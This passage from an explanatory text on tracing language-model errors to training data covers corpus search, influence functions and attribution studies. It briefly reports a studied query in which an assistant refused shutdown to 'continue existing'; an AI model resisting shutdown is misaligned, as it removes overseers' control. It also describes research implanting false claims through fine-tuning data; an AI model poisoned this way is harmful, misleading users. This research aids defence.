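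Repeating the claim in varied documents also helps models learn it. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed the number of different prompts used to generate them. More variety made little difference to how models answered direct questions, but it made them apply the claim more often in related tasks. For plausible claims, repeated training on a smaller set worked about as well as training once on a large one. For one implausible claim, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered its acceptance from 80% to 50%, even with the same total amount of training.

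Experiments with Krestnikov's mathematical problems and with fine-tuning on prose also support the role of consistency. Slocum and colleagues began with documents that contradicted the intended story and mentioned the claim only vaguely. Revising the documents to agree with the story made models much more likely to learn the claim, as did stating it more directly. Making the documents look more realistic had much less effect. But consistency doesn't always cancel the advantage of the correct answer. Krestnikov also tested a fixed rule that changed only the first multiplication in each problem. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer still had a 55.6% share, for unknown reasons.

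The evidence that models learn a falsehood more easily when nothing contradicts it is less complete. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) fine-tuned four models on pairs of conflicting facts. The models retained both facts, with average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41 in GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.66 for a fact without a rival. A contradicting statement therefore weakened the first fact without erasing it. Slocum and colleagues found that a false claim was easier to implant if the model already gave it a fairly high probability, which accounted for about 60% of the variation in success on most measures. This fits the idea that contradicting text protects against a falsehood, but a claim can also seem plausible for other reasons. To test the idea directly, researchers would have to vary the number of corrections in a pretraining corpus. Until then, it is a reasonable conjecture that models inherit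 obscure myths with no published correction more easily than famous ones.

Results conflict on whether models are more likely to believe claims from credible-looking sources. Slocum and colleagues replaced the fictional people and institutions in their documents with well-known ones, and in another version removed all affiliations. Neither change had a strong effect, although replacing technical language with everyday words somewhat weakened the models' belief in the claim on some tests. *Taken out of context* (2023) describes an experiment in which the source did matter. Researchers fine-tuned models on conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two invented news outlets, along with unattributed examples that agreed with one outlet more often than the other. The models learned to follow the more reliable outlet because the data showed which one was usually right, not because it looked more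 respectable.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models prompts containing conflicting information from different sources. The models preferred government and newspaper sources to individuals and social media, but repeating the information from the less credible source could reverse this preference. Because the conflicts were in the prompts rather than the training data, it remains a conjecture that a false claim in a newspaper influences pretraining more than the same claim on a forum.

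## Searching the training data for the false statement

Outside a controlled corpus, researchers must search billions of documents for a false statement. *Fact tracing* means finding the training documents that state a given claim. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) introduced a benchmark for it. Counterfactual retraining also requires fact tracing, because researchers must find the documents that state a falsehood before they can remove them.

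### Exact matches

The simplest method is to search for an exact string of words. Reading trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long, so the software sorts the corpus once in advance. Suppose the whole corpus is "the moon orbits the Earth and the Earth orbits the Sun". We can start at any of its eleven words and read to the end, which gives eleven overlapping strings called *suffixes*. In alphabetical order, "the Earth and the Earth orbits the Sun" comes eighth and "the Earth orbits the Sun" comes ninth. Sorting puts all suffixes that begin with "the Earth" next to each other, and there are two, so the phrase occurs twice.

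A *suffix array* stores the starting positions of a text's suffixes, sorted alphabetically by suffix. To find a phrase, the software checks whether it comes before or after the suffix in the middle of the list, then discards the half that can't contain it. Repeating this about 40 times is enough for a trillion entries.

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) used suffix arrays to index four open corpora with 5 trillion tokens in total. Counting a phrase in RedPajama, a 1.4-trillion-token corpus among the four, took less than 20 milliseconds on average. The index is 3.5 times the size of the tokenized text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a compressed index that is only 44% of the size of the text but slower to search. It indexed 46 terabytes, including three crawls from early 2025 by Common Crawl, which publishes copies of web pages. Searching for a short phrase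 took up to 0.4 seconds, and searching for a 1,000-byte passage took up to 25 seconds.

### Tracing one answer

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of search to a model's whole answer. The tool compares an answer from OLMo, the Allen Institute's family of open models, with all of the roughly 3.2 billion documents used in the model's pretraining and post-training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives an example of an answer that begins "Celine Dion is a Canadian singer".

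The software splits the answer into tokens. For each word, it finds the longest passage that starts there and also occurs word for word in the training data. It ignores passages that run past the end of a sentence and those inside a longer match. The matches for the Dion answer include "Born on March 30, 1968, in", "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" and "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

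Next, the software selects the most distinctive matches. It multiplies the corpus frequencies of all the tokens in each match, so long passages with rare words get the lowest products. It keeps the matches with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer, or 23 for an answer of 458 tokens, the average length in a test of 98 conversations. For each match, it retrieves up to ten documents, chosen at random if there are more than ten. These steps took 4.46 seconds on average. Finally, it merges overlapping matches, ranks the documents by how many important words they share with the question and answer, and highlights the matches for the user.

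A highlighted passage can still be wrong. "Born on March 30, 1968, in" does not contain Dion's name, so a matching page could be about anyone born that day. If the model had given Dion another singer's birthday, the wrong date would probably have matched too. A false answer that combines pieces of true statements can therefore be highlighted in full. The user has to open the matching documents to check the answer, and these are often about something else. When Liu, Blanton and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the top-ranked document for each answer, it rated 63.3% as on topic.

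### Searching by keywords and by meaning

Exact matching misses pages that state the same claim in other words. *BM25*, a standard formula in search engines, ranks documents by the words they share with the query, in any order. In its usual form, the score of a document is

score = Σ idf(w) · f · (k + 1) / [f + k · (1 − b + b · ℓ)]

The sum covers every word w in the query. Here f is the number of times w appears in the document, ℓ is the document's length divided by the average length, and k and b are constants, often 1.2 and 0.75. The weight idf(w) is higher for rarer words. If n of the N documents contain w, a common version is

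idf(w) = ln[1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)]

Suppose 100 documents in a collection of a million contain "goldfish" and 50,000 contain "seconds". The weights are then about 9.2 and 3.0, so a match on "goldfish" counts about three times as much. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. In a document of average length, a word that appears ten times counts about twice as much as one that appears once.

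BM25 scores don't depend on what a document says about those words. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *FASTTRACK*, used BM25 to look for evidence that a company called Alloy Digital reached more than 100 million unique visitors a month. The first result gave over 221 million, which supports the claim. The second said "over 95 million", which they count as a contradiction, although strictly it leaves the question open. The third was about a franchise that had sold more than 26 million units. The results also depend on how the query is worded. When the researchers paraphrased the queries in another dataset, the share of top results that supported the claim fell from 83% to 62%.

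*Embedding search* handles paraphrases better in principle. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings, and the software finds the documents whose lists are closest to the query's. But two texts can be similar without making the same claim. When Chen and colleagues searched for the fact that "Comptroller of Maryland" is a legal term in Maryland, one embedding method returned texts about the mayor of Moscow and an embassy in Nicosia.

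Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared BM25 and embedding search on about 5,400 facts. They searched C4, the 365 million web passages that made up the entire training corpus of their 8-billion-parameter model. A passage stating the fact appeared in the top ten results for 84.5% of the facts with BM25 and 82.6% with embedding search. All of these facts were true, however, and a search for a falsehood may also return many corrections.

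### Checking whether a document states the claim

An *entailing document* is a training document that states or directly implies the claim. To find such documents among the search results, Chang and colleagues used a model trained to detect whether one text implies another. The model scored each passage three sentences at a time, and they kept the highest score. They checked 100 accepted and 100 rejected passages by hand and found error rates of 13% and 11%, respectively. More than half of the errors were borderline cases.

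This procedure could count a page that refutes a myth as a source of it, because the few sentences that state the myth could score highly on their own.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 read the candidates instead. They tested it on 10,000 pieces of evidence based on Wikipedia revisions, many of which contradict each other. Its F1 score, which combines precision and completeness, was 0.91, compared with 0.55 for BM25. But it sometimes reasoned badly about dates. For example, it accepted a report of 182 confirmed COVID-19 cases in the Indian state of Kerala on 28 March 2020 as support for the claim that Kerala had more than 20 by 14 March, although most of those cases could have appeared in the two weeks between. Having a large model read billions of documents for every query would also cost too much, so a cheaper search has to narrow them down first.

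### Invented packages, meetings and degrees

Ravichander and colleagues applied corpus search to several kinds of error. In their first case study, they asked models to solve programming problems from the website Stack Overflow. They collected every package that the models' code imported but Python's public index lacked, then searched a corpus for each name.

| Model | Corpus searched | Names found |
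|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Dolma | 28 of 73 (38%) |
| Llama-2-7B | C4 | 23 of 53 (43%) |
| Llama-2-13B | C4 | 26 of 58 (45%) |
| Llama-2-70B | C4 | 31 of 61 (51%) |
| Llama-3-8B | C4 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Llama-3-70B | C4 | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 of 25 (52%) |

Only OLMo's names were compared with the model's own training data. Meta and OpenAI have not released their training data, so the other rows use public web collections that may resemble it. The samples are also small, so sampling error alone gives 95% confidence intervals of about 28–50% for OLMo and 54–85% for Llama-3-70B.

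Llama-3-70B produced fewer names that appear in C4 than Llama-2-70B did (21 instead of 31). Its percentage is higher because the number of names that do not appear there fell much further, from 30 to 8. The higher percentage in the table therefore does not mean that better models inherit a larger number of errors.

Some of the names are not mistakes. Ravichander and colleagues found that some packages appear in the public index under a different name. One of Llama-3-70B's supposed inventions, "pythoncom", is a real module that programmers install as part of the package pywin32. Another, "moveit_commander", belongs to robotics software that its developers distribute separately. Code that imports these modules can work. Other matches were the placeholders and local file names discussed earlier. The researchers read matching documents for only five names per model, so they cannot say how many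 matches were of each kind. The percentages therefore measure how often a name occurs in a corpus, and the share of inherited falsehoods could be much lower.

The second case study used pairs of famous people who could not have met, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. The prompts asked about their "famous meeting". The researchers took 100 answers describing such meetings from each of OLMo, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B. The two names rarely occurred in the same document. This is good evidence against inheritance, because nearly any account of a meeting, however worded, would have to name both people. Again, only OLMo's answers were checked against its own corpus.

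The third case study used questions about whether any US senator had both represented a particular state and attended a particular college. The correct answer was always no, but the models often named someone. For 500 such errors, the corpus used for the Llama models commonly contained a Wikipedia article with the senator's real education. The models may therefore have failed to learn or recall a fact that was available to them.

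It is harder to rule out that the corpus also contained the false claim, because the researchers looked for it in only ten of the documents that mentioned both the senator and the wrong college. If one in ten of those documents made the claim, a random sample of ten would miss it about 35% of the time.

### When the search finds a match

Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. In one of their examples, OLMo gave a correct calculation of the number of ways to choose four items from ten, which is 210. The same line of arithmetic appears in its post-training data. As in the earlier example of 2¹⁰⁰, the model may have memorized the line or worked it out.

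None of these searches examines the model. If two models were trained on the same corpus and only one repeated a myth, a search for that myth would give the same results for both. Chang and colleagues also found that further training on passages retrieved by BM25 raised the probability of the answer less than further training on passages chosen by a gradient method.

*Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether counts of words and phrases in the training data can predict wrong answers. It uses two open models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and their training corpus, RedPajama. For general knowledge questions, it scores each answer by how often phrases from the question occur in the corpus. A randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 60% of the time, compared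 with 50% by chance. Answers that were themselves very common in the corpus were often wrong.

The counts were more useful when combined with the probability that the model gave its own answer. On one set of questions, this combination distinguished right answers from wrong ones with 73% accuracy, compared with 64% for the best method using the probability alone, though results varied a lot between runs. On another set, accuracy rose only from 77.6% to 78.1%. Counting how often the words occur is therefore a poor substitute for reading the documents.

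### When the search finds nothing

A failed search is weak evidence that a claim is absent from the training data if the claim could easily appear in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming the variables and functions, which interrupts exact matches. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a competing method at ranking the true source first. It did better on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. Paraphrased prose should cause the same problem, since a myth retold in new words shares only short fragments with the model's answer.

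The corpus may also imply a falsehood that no document states. In the Lagos example, a search for the conclusion would not find the false distances that imply it.

A search can sometimes help explain an error even if it finds no false statement. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) used Dolma to count how often people, places and other entities occurred in OLMo's training data. OLMo recognized a fact more readily when the statement began with a frequent entity and ended with a rare one than when the order was reversed. A model may therefore reject a true statement because of how it is phrased, even if nothing in the corpus contradicts it.

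A negative result also requires a complete index. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) checked whether OLMo-2 had trained on the paper's unpublished texts. The search tool that Ravichander and colleagues had used did not cover OLMo-2's data, so the paper compared every sentence of those texts with the full training set. This was a check for leaked test material rather than an attempt to trace errors, but showing that a corpus lacks a falsehood requires a similarly thorough search.

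### A nonsense phrase in a closed corpus

Most developers of leading models do not publish their training data, so outsiders must rely on indirect evidence. A well-known example is the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which names a laboratory technique that does not exist. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a published paper and reported it in November 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent research, suggested that it came from a 1959 article printed in two columns, where "vegetative" appeared in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right.

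*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the phrase to two articles from the 1950s in *Bacteriological Reviews*, where the scanning process had joined words from neighboring columns. The phrase then appeared in two Iranian papers, in 2017 and 2019, apparently because of a separate mistake in translating the name of a real technique, scanning electron microscopy. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

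To find out which language models had learned the phrase, the investigators gave them extracts from the original articles to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced the phrase. Snoswell and colleagues concluded from what they knew about the models' training data that GPT-3 had most likely learned it from Common Crawl. Kevin Witzenberger told Freethink, in *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, that the difference between older models and GPT-3 shows roughly when the phrase entered the training data.

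The models probably inherited the phrase, because a model that had not been trained on it would be more likely to continue with a sensible term. It is less certain when the phrase entered the training data. GPT-3 is more than 100 times as large as GPT-2, so it might have retained a rare phrase that was also in GPT-2's training data but that GPT-2 failed to learn. The test also cannot show whether the models learned the phrase from the scanned articles, the Iranian papers or both.

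Snoswell and colleagues do not report searching Common Crawl, which they describe as too large for most researchers to work with. The compressed index that Xu and colleagues released two months later makes such searches much more practical. Xu and colleagues estimate that 1,500 machines could index all of Common Crawl in 19 hours. But the crawls they have indexed so far date from 2025, five years after GPT-3's release, and may include news reports explaining that the phrase is nonsense. An older crawl would be better to search, but even a match there would show only that the phrase was on the web at the time, because OpenAI has not published the list of pages it kept for training.

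## Influence functions and what they show about wrong answers

A corpus search gives the same result whichever model we are investigating, and counterfactual retraining takes too much compute for large models. An *influence function* uses the existing model's gradients to estimate the effect of retraining without a given document. Statisticians introduced the method in the 1970s. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

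### From one document to one answer

Let θ stand for all of a model's parameters and L(z, θ) for the loss on a document z. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over N documents. Now we give one document, z_m, a small extra weight ε:

θ*(ε) = the θ that minimizes (1/N) · Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε · L(z_m, θ)

Setting ε to 1/N is the same as adding another copy of the document, and setting it to −1/N is the same as removing it.

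At the minimum, the gradient of the whole expression is zero. The extra weight adds ε · ∇L(z_m), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss, so the parameters must move until the rest of the expression has an equal and opposite gradient. The distance depends on the *Hessian*, H, a table showing how fast each slope changes as each parameter changes. If Δθ is the movement, then H · Δθ = −ε · ∇L(z_m), and therefore

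Δθ = −ε · H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. In directions where the loss curves steeply, a small movement is enough to restore the balance. In flat directions, the parameters move further.

We also need to know what this movement does to the answer. Let the query z_q be a question together with the answer we want to explain. Multiplying its gradient by Δθ gives the change in its loss, which falls as the answer becomes more probable. Papers differ on the sign, but here a positive influence means that the document makes the answer more probable:

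influence(z_m, z_q) = ∇L(z_q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m)

The raised T means we multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results. A document with a high positive influence is a *proponent* of the answer, whether the answer is true or false.

### Two small examples

The idealized model from earlier learned a myth from 700 pages and the correct fact from 300. Its only parameter, θ, sets the probability of the myth, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and training ends at p = 0.7. The gradient is −(1 − p) = −0.3 for a page that states the myth and p = 0.7 for a page that states the fact. These average to zero over all 1,000 pages because training ends at the minimum. The Hessian is p(1 − p) = 0.21. The query is the myth, so its gradient is also −0.3.

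Influence of a page with the myth: (−0.3) · (−0.3) / 0.21 = 0.43

Influence of a page with the fact: (−0.3) · 0.7 / 0.21 = −1.00

We estimate the effect of removing a page by multiplying its influence by −1/1,000. Removing one page with the myth lowers log p by 0.00043, which takes p from 0.7000 to 0.6997. The exact calculation gives the same result. But the method is accurate only for small changes, so we cannot add up the estimates for all 700 pages.

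A model with two parameters can also guess. Suppose each page in a corpus gives the language of a film. One parameter sets how likely "English" is for films in general, and the other adjusts this for one French film. The corpus has 900 pages about other films, 80% of them about films in English, and 100 pages about the French film, 70 of which wrongly give its language as English. The trained model gives "English" a probability of 0.8 for other films and 0.7 for the French film. The Hessian has the rows (0.165, 0.021) and (0.021, 0.021).

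The query is the false answer "English" for the French film, with the gradient (−0.3, −0.3). A page that makes this claim has the same gradient, and its influence is 4.29. A page about an English film has the gradient (−0.2, 0), and its influence is exactly zero. Without the Hessian, the scores would be the dot products of the gradients, 0.18 and 0.06, and pages about other films would seem to contribute to the false answer.

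Now suppose the corpus has no pages about the French film and 1,000 pages about others, again 80% in English. The model still gives "English" a probability of 0.8 for the French film, but now it is generalizing from the other films. The Hessian has no inverse because the data don't determine the second parameter. Researchers usually solve this by adding a small positive number, called *damping*, along its diagonal. With damping of 0.01, each page about another English film has an influence of 0.24, and these true pages are the only proponents of the false answer.

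### Making the calculation feasible

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has 64 quintillion entries, far too many to store. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats each layer of the model separately. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has about 67 million weights, so its part of the Hessian would still have 4.5 quadrillion entries. EK-FAC replaces it with two tables totaling 285 million entries, one for how the inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at the outputs vary together. It uses these tables to choose a set of directions, then measures the curvature along each from sampled gradients. The software can then divide by the curvature plus damping in each direction, which avoids inverting a huge table.

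The other large computation is finding the gradients of the training documents, which for a whole corpus takes about as much work as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues therefore multiplied each query's gradient by the inverse Hessian first and stored the results in compressed form, so they could use one pass over the documents for dozens of queries. They still searched only part of the corpus, usually at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, and they left out the attention layers.

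### How influence changed with model size

Grosse and colleagues compared four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one query, an assistant refused to consent to being shut down, saying that it would prefer to "continue existing". For the smallest model, the most influential training sequences contained similar words but were about unrelated subjects, such as Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the most influential sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a crew prepares to leave a computer named Hal. When the researchers translated the query into Korean and Turkish, the English sequences had almost no influence in the smallest model but more in the larger ones.

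Researchers also used influence functions to trace a false answer that a user had asked for. The user claimed to have a condition that made true text seem false and asked who the prime minister of Canada was. The assistant named Justin Bieber and invented a list of his achievements. For the smallest model, the 50 most influential training sequences all contained words from the answer, such as "Nickelback". For the largest, they included political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures. This suggests that the larger model had learned how parody works and applied it to a new subject.

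Model size made less difference for simple facts. At every size, the 100 most influential sequences often contained the information needed for a correct answer, but no single sequence explained an answer. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1% of sequences accounted for 12–52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. Adding another copy of a sequence rarely raised an answer's probability by more than about 10%.

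A sequence had substantial influence only if the phrases related to the question came before those related to the answer. A page that says "three seconds is how long a goldfish remembers" might therefore have little influence on the answer when someone asks how long a goldfish remembers. These results are from 2023, and the models were small even then, so the change from shared words to shared themes may happen at a different size in current models.

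### Stating a fact and influencing an answer

Chang and colleagues compared BM25 and embedding search with a gradient method they call *TrackStar*, using the same 5,415 facts and the whole of C4, the training corpus of their 8-billion-parameter model. A typical prompt was "Carleton College is located in the following country:", and the answer was "USA". TrackStar converts the gradient of each passage and each query into a shorter list of numbers:

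G(z) = R^(−1/2) · P · [∇L(z) / √V]

V is the typical squared size of each parameter's gradient, which the training software had already recorded. Dividing by its square root prevents a few parameters with large gradients from dominating. P is a table of random numbers that shrinks each gradient from billions of entries to a list of 65,536, while roughly preserving how similar two gradients are. The researchers could therefore compute each passage's list once and reuse it for every query, although the lists took up 87 terabytes.

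R approximates the Hessian of the shortened gradients. Chang and colleagues estimated it partly from the test questions, so that wording shared by many questions, such as "is located in the following country", would count for less. Finally, TrackStar scales both lists to length 1 before multiplying them. This prevents long passages from ranking highly just because they have large gradients. The resulting score ranks passages but no longer estimates how much the answer's probability would change.

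The researchers used two tests to compare TrackStar with other methods. The first, *mean reciprocal rank*, measures how well a method finds entailing documents. A query scores 1 if the top result states the fact, 1/2 if the first result to state it is in second place, 1/3 if it is in third, and so on, and the scores are averaged over all queries. The second test measures influence. For each of the top ten passages retrieved for a query, the researchers took a single training step on that passage, starting from the finished model, and measured the change in the answer's probability. They then averaged the ten changes.

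| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Change after one training step |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Embedding search | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| Gradients without R or scaling | 0.003 | +0.04% |
| Gradients with scaling but without R | 0.252 | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | +2.11% |

BM25 was about twice as good at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar found changed the model more than twice as much. The gap was not due to BM25 retrieving poor examples, since in a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, even those labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar retrieved.

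The one-step test somewhat favours gradient methods because a training step moves the model along the passage's gradient, and TrackStar chooses passages whose gradients resemble the query's. The test also measures the effect of one more step at the end of training. A model that has already learned a fact well may gain little from further training on it, even if it learned the fact from similar pages. The results therefore show that a document can state an answer but have little effect on the finished model, and that other documents can have more, but they do not show that entailing documents were unimportant during pretraining.

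As the models grew and trained for longer, TrackStar's top passages more often stated the fact. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models depend more on such passages.

A document's content also only partly predicts its influence in fine-tuning. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used EK-FAC to find which examples of bad advice made a model misaligned. The most influential examples were more often overconfident and clearly wrong, but the correlation was moderate. Choosing training examples by these qualities changed the rate of misaligned answers less than choosing them by influence.

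### The 1,592 wrong answers

Chang and colleagues then took 1,592 questions that the model had answered incorrectly and looked for proponents of its wrong answers. For 28.5% of these answers, TrackStar found at least one passage that stated the answer. Such passages made up 7.1% of all proponents, while a much larger share matched only part of the question or answer.

Many of these answers were not errors, so it does not follow that 28.5% of the errors were inherited. For Ricky Gervais's occupation, the expected answer was "comedian" and the model's was "actor", but he is both. For the location of Victoria Park, the expected answer was "Australia" and the model's was "United Kingdom", but both countries have one. One odd question was which country "City" is in. The expected answer was Finland, and the model's was the United States. The top proponent of the model's answer was a page about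 Many, a town in Louisiana, which included the words "Many city is located in Louisiana".

Chang and colleagues later removed the ambiguous questions by hand, along with outputs that did not answer the question. This left 966 wrong answers, about three-fifths of the original set, but the 28.5% figure comes from the full set. The entailment check also wrongly accepts some passages.

However, TrackStar probably missed some false statements in the corpus. In searches for true facts, it placed an entailing passage in the top ten for 51.5% of them, compared with 84.5% for BM25, so it found about 61% as many. If it missed statements of the wrong answers at the same rate, C4 would contain such a statement for about 47% of them instead of 28.5%. This is a rough estimate, and it again includes answers that were correct. A passage that TrackStar ranks low may also have had little effect on the model.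 To find out whether the model inherited an answer, it would be better to search for passages that state the answer and then estimate their influence.

Partial matches were so common that most of the real errors were probably guesses. The model answered that *Présent* is in English, but the correct answer was French. One of the top proponents was a page that repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in" followed by various lists of languages, nearly all including English. The page has no information about *Présent*, but it could make "English" a more likely answer to any question about language.

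However, this result depends on the choice of questions. Chang and colleagues chose facts of very different frequencies, and for 2,000 of the 5,415, fewer than about 100 passages in C4 mentioned both names. They did not look for popular misconceptions, and few people write false statements about where an obscure person died. A similar test on myths like the goldfish one would probably find many more passages that state the false answer.

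### How to read a list of proponents

The table shows what some of the leading proponents had in common with the question and answer.

| Model's answer | A leading proponent | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria Park is in the United Kingdom (expected: Australia) | A description of Victoria Park in London | The whole claim |
| *Présent* is in English (expected: French) | A page that repeats lists of languages | The answer |
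| Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa (correct) | A biography of a professor named Alemayehu Mariam | A first name |
| Disneyland is named after Walt Disney (correct) | A page about Gerlaw City, named after Robert Gerlaw | The relation |
| Cadillac was formed in Detroit (correct) | A page about a comics podcast | Nothing relevant |

If the leading proponents contain a false claim, the model probably inherited it. If they share only a name, a relation or a common answer with the query, the model more likely generalized from them, as in the French film example. An irrelevant proponent, like the podcast page, probably reflects an error in the method.

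The three correct answers in the table also had proponents that did not state the fact, so partial matches do not show that an answer is false. For example, a model that has never learned where Alemayehu Shumye died could guess Addis Ababa because his name is Ethiopian, and it would be right. If he had died in Nairobi, the same passages might have led to the same answer, which would then be an error of generalization.

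Partial matches do not prove that the model guessed, either. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a small model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and then another without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one half. The full model could recall 261 facts that the filtered model could not, so it had almost certainly learned them from the removed sentences. The researchers then used K-FAC, a simpler form of EK-FAC, to find the ten most influential sentences for each of these facts. Yet only 19% of those sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, while 66% mentioned just one.

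From these lists alone, we might have concluded that the model was guessing. Some sentences with one name may have helped, since the filter had removed many of those too. But others seem to rank highly because of the method. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which makes a single name count for more in a very short text.

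The retraining also showed how often a model can answer correctly without direct evidence. Among facts for which Wikipedia had at least ten sentences with both names, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3% when the researchers removed the supporting sentences. The questions were multiple choice, and the filter may have missed some wordings, so the small drop does not show that the sentences hardly mattered. But if a model can guess a true fact this way, it can presumably guess a false one too, even when its corpus also states the falsehood. Finding an influential page with the false claim is therefore good evidence of inheritance, but the model might have given the same answer without that page.

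A list of proponents is stronger evidence when it includes pages with the false claim than when it does not. Many such pages are unlikely to rank near the top by accident. If none appear, the method may have missed them, the model may have learned the claim so well that the pages no longer have large gradients, or it may have learned the claim from thousands of pages that each contributed a little.

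### Facts and procedures

Some answers require the model to work something out, and these have different kinds of proponents. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions, chosen so that it got half of them wrong, and 40 mathematical ones. They then ranked 5 million pretraining documents by influence.

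For the 7-billion-parameter model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, which was asked more obscure factual questions, they contained the answer for 30% of the factual questions and none of the mathematical ones. The answers to many of the arithmetic steps did appear in the 5 million documents, but not in the most influential ones.

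The influential documents for mathematical questions often showed how to solve similar problems. For questions about the slope of a line between two points, the 100 most influential documents included the formula or a program for it in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and all 20 for the larger one. A document that was influential for one slope question also tended to be influential for others with different numbers, while factual questions mostly had no such overlap.

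If the findings of Ruis and colleagues also apply to wrong calculations, the training documents that made GPT-3's wrong answer to 1241 × 123 more likely would be other multiplications. But those documents would probably support a correct answer too, so we could use them to find where the model learned the method, but not why it made the mistake.

The 5 million documents were only a sample of the pretraining data, and Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might depend on rare documents outside that sample. They think this is unlikely, partly because the documents they found were so relevant, but they describe their results as "evidence, and not proof".

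### Comparing the wrong answer with the right one

A document can raise the probability of a false answer just because it is about the same subject, in which case it may raise the probability of the correct answer too. To exclude such documents, we can subtract one influence from the other:

contrast(z_m) = influence(z_m, false answer) − influence(z_m, correct answer)

Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, tested this idea on inherited errors. They changed some of the summaries in a dataset of news articles and summaries, for example by replacing England with China in 2,383 of them. A model fine-tuned on this data made the same substitutions when it summarized new articles. For each substitution, the researchers then tried to trace five of the model's wrong summaries back to the altered examples.

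They trained one copy of the model for a few steps towards the corrected summaries and another towards the wrong ones, instead of computing an influence function. They looked for training examples that the first copy predicted worse than the second, then trained a classifier to recognize examples like the 500 with the highest scores.

They measured success by average precision, which is 100% if every altered example ranks above all the others. Their method reached 93%, compared with 13% for BM25 and 3% for TracIn, an older gradient method. Most of the improvement came from the comparison with the corrected summary. Without that comparison, average precision fell from 96% to 18% in the test where Belfast replaced London.

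Ladhak and colleagues also retrained models on real data after removing the examples that their method identified. In summaries of *New York Times* articles, the share that named a person who was not in the article fell from 18.1% to 5.2%. The best older method removed the same number of examples but reduced the share only to 14.3%. This is much more direct evidence than a ranking, because removing the suspected examples made the errors rarer.

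The contrast has worked less well for facts from pretraining. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked Wikipedia sentences by how much more they supported the correct answer than a wrong one, at most 26% of the top ten mentioned both halves of the fact. Fine-tuning data is smaller and more uniform, which may make its errors easier to trace. The errors in the altered summaries were also all inherited, so they don't test the method on errors that a model forms from accurate data. Ladhak and colleagues write that removing the highest-ranked examples might not help with those errors.

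## How reliable data attribution is

Ladhak and colleagues could check their method because they had planted the errors themselves. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also planted false facts in the fine-tuning data of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One set of examples replaced Ag with Na, and another replaced Canada with Korea. The fine-tuned models gave the planted falsehoods in 78–87% of tests, while models fine-tuned on clean data never did. These errors are almost entirely inherited, and we know which documents caused them.

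Methods differ enormously on such tests. When the planted examples were harmful answers instead of false facts, they made up at most 4% of the ten documents ranked highest by an ordinary influence function, and at least 99% of those ranked highest by RepT. RepT, which Li and colleagues developed, compares the model's activations and the gradients with respect to those activations, instead of the gradients with respect to its parameters. But harmful answers differ from ordinary instructions in tone and subject, so they may be easier to find than one false fact in an otherwise normal text.

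### Invented facts with known sources

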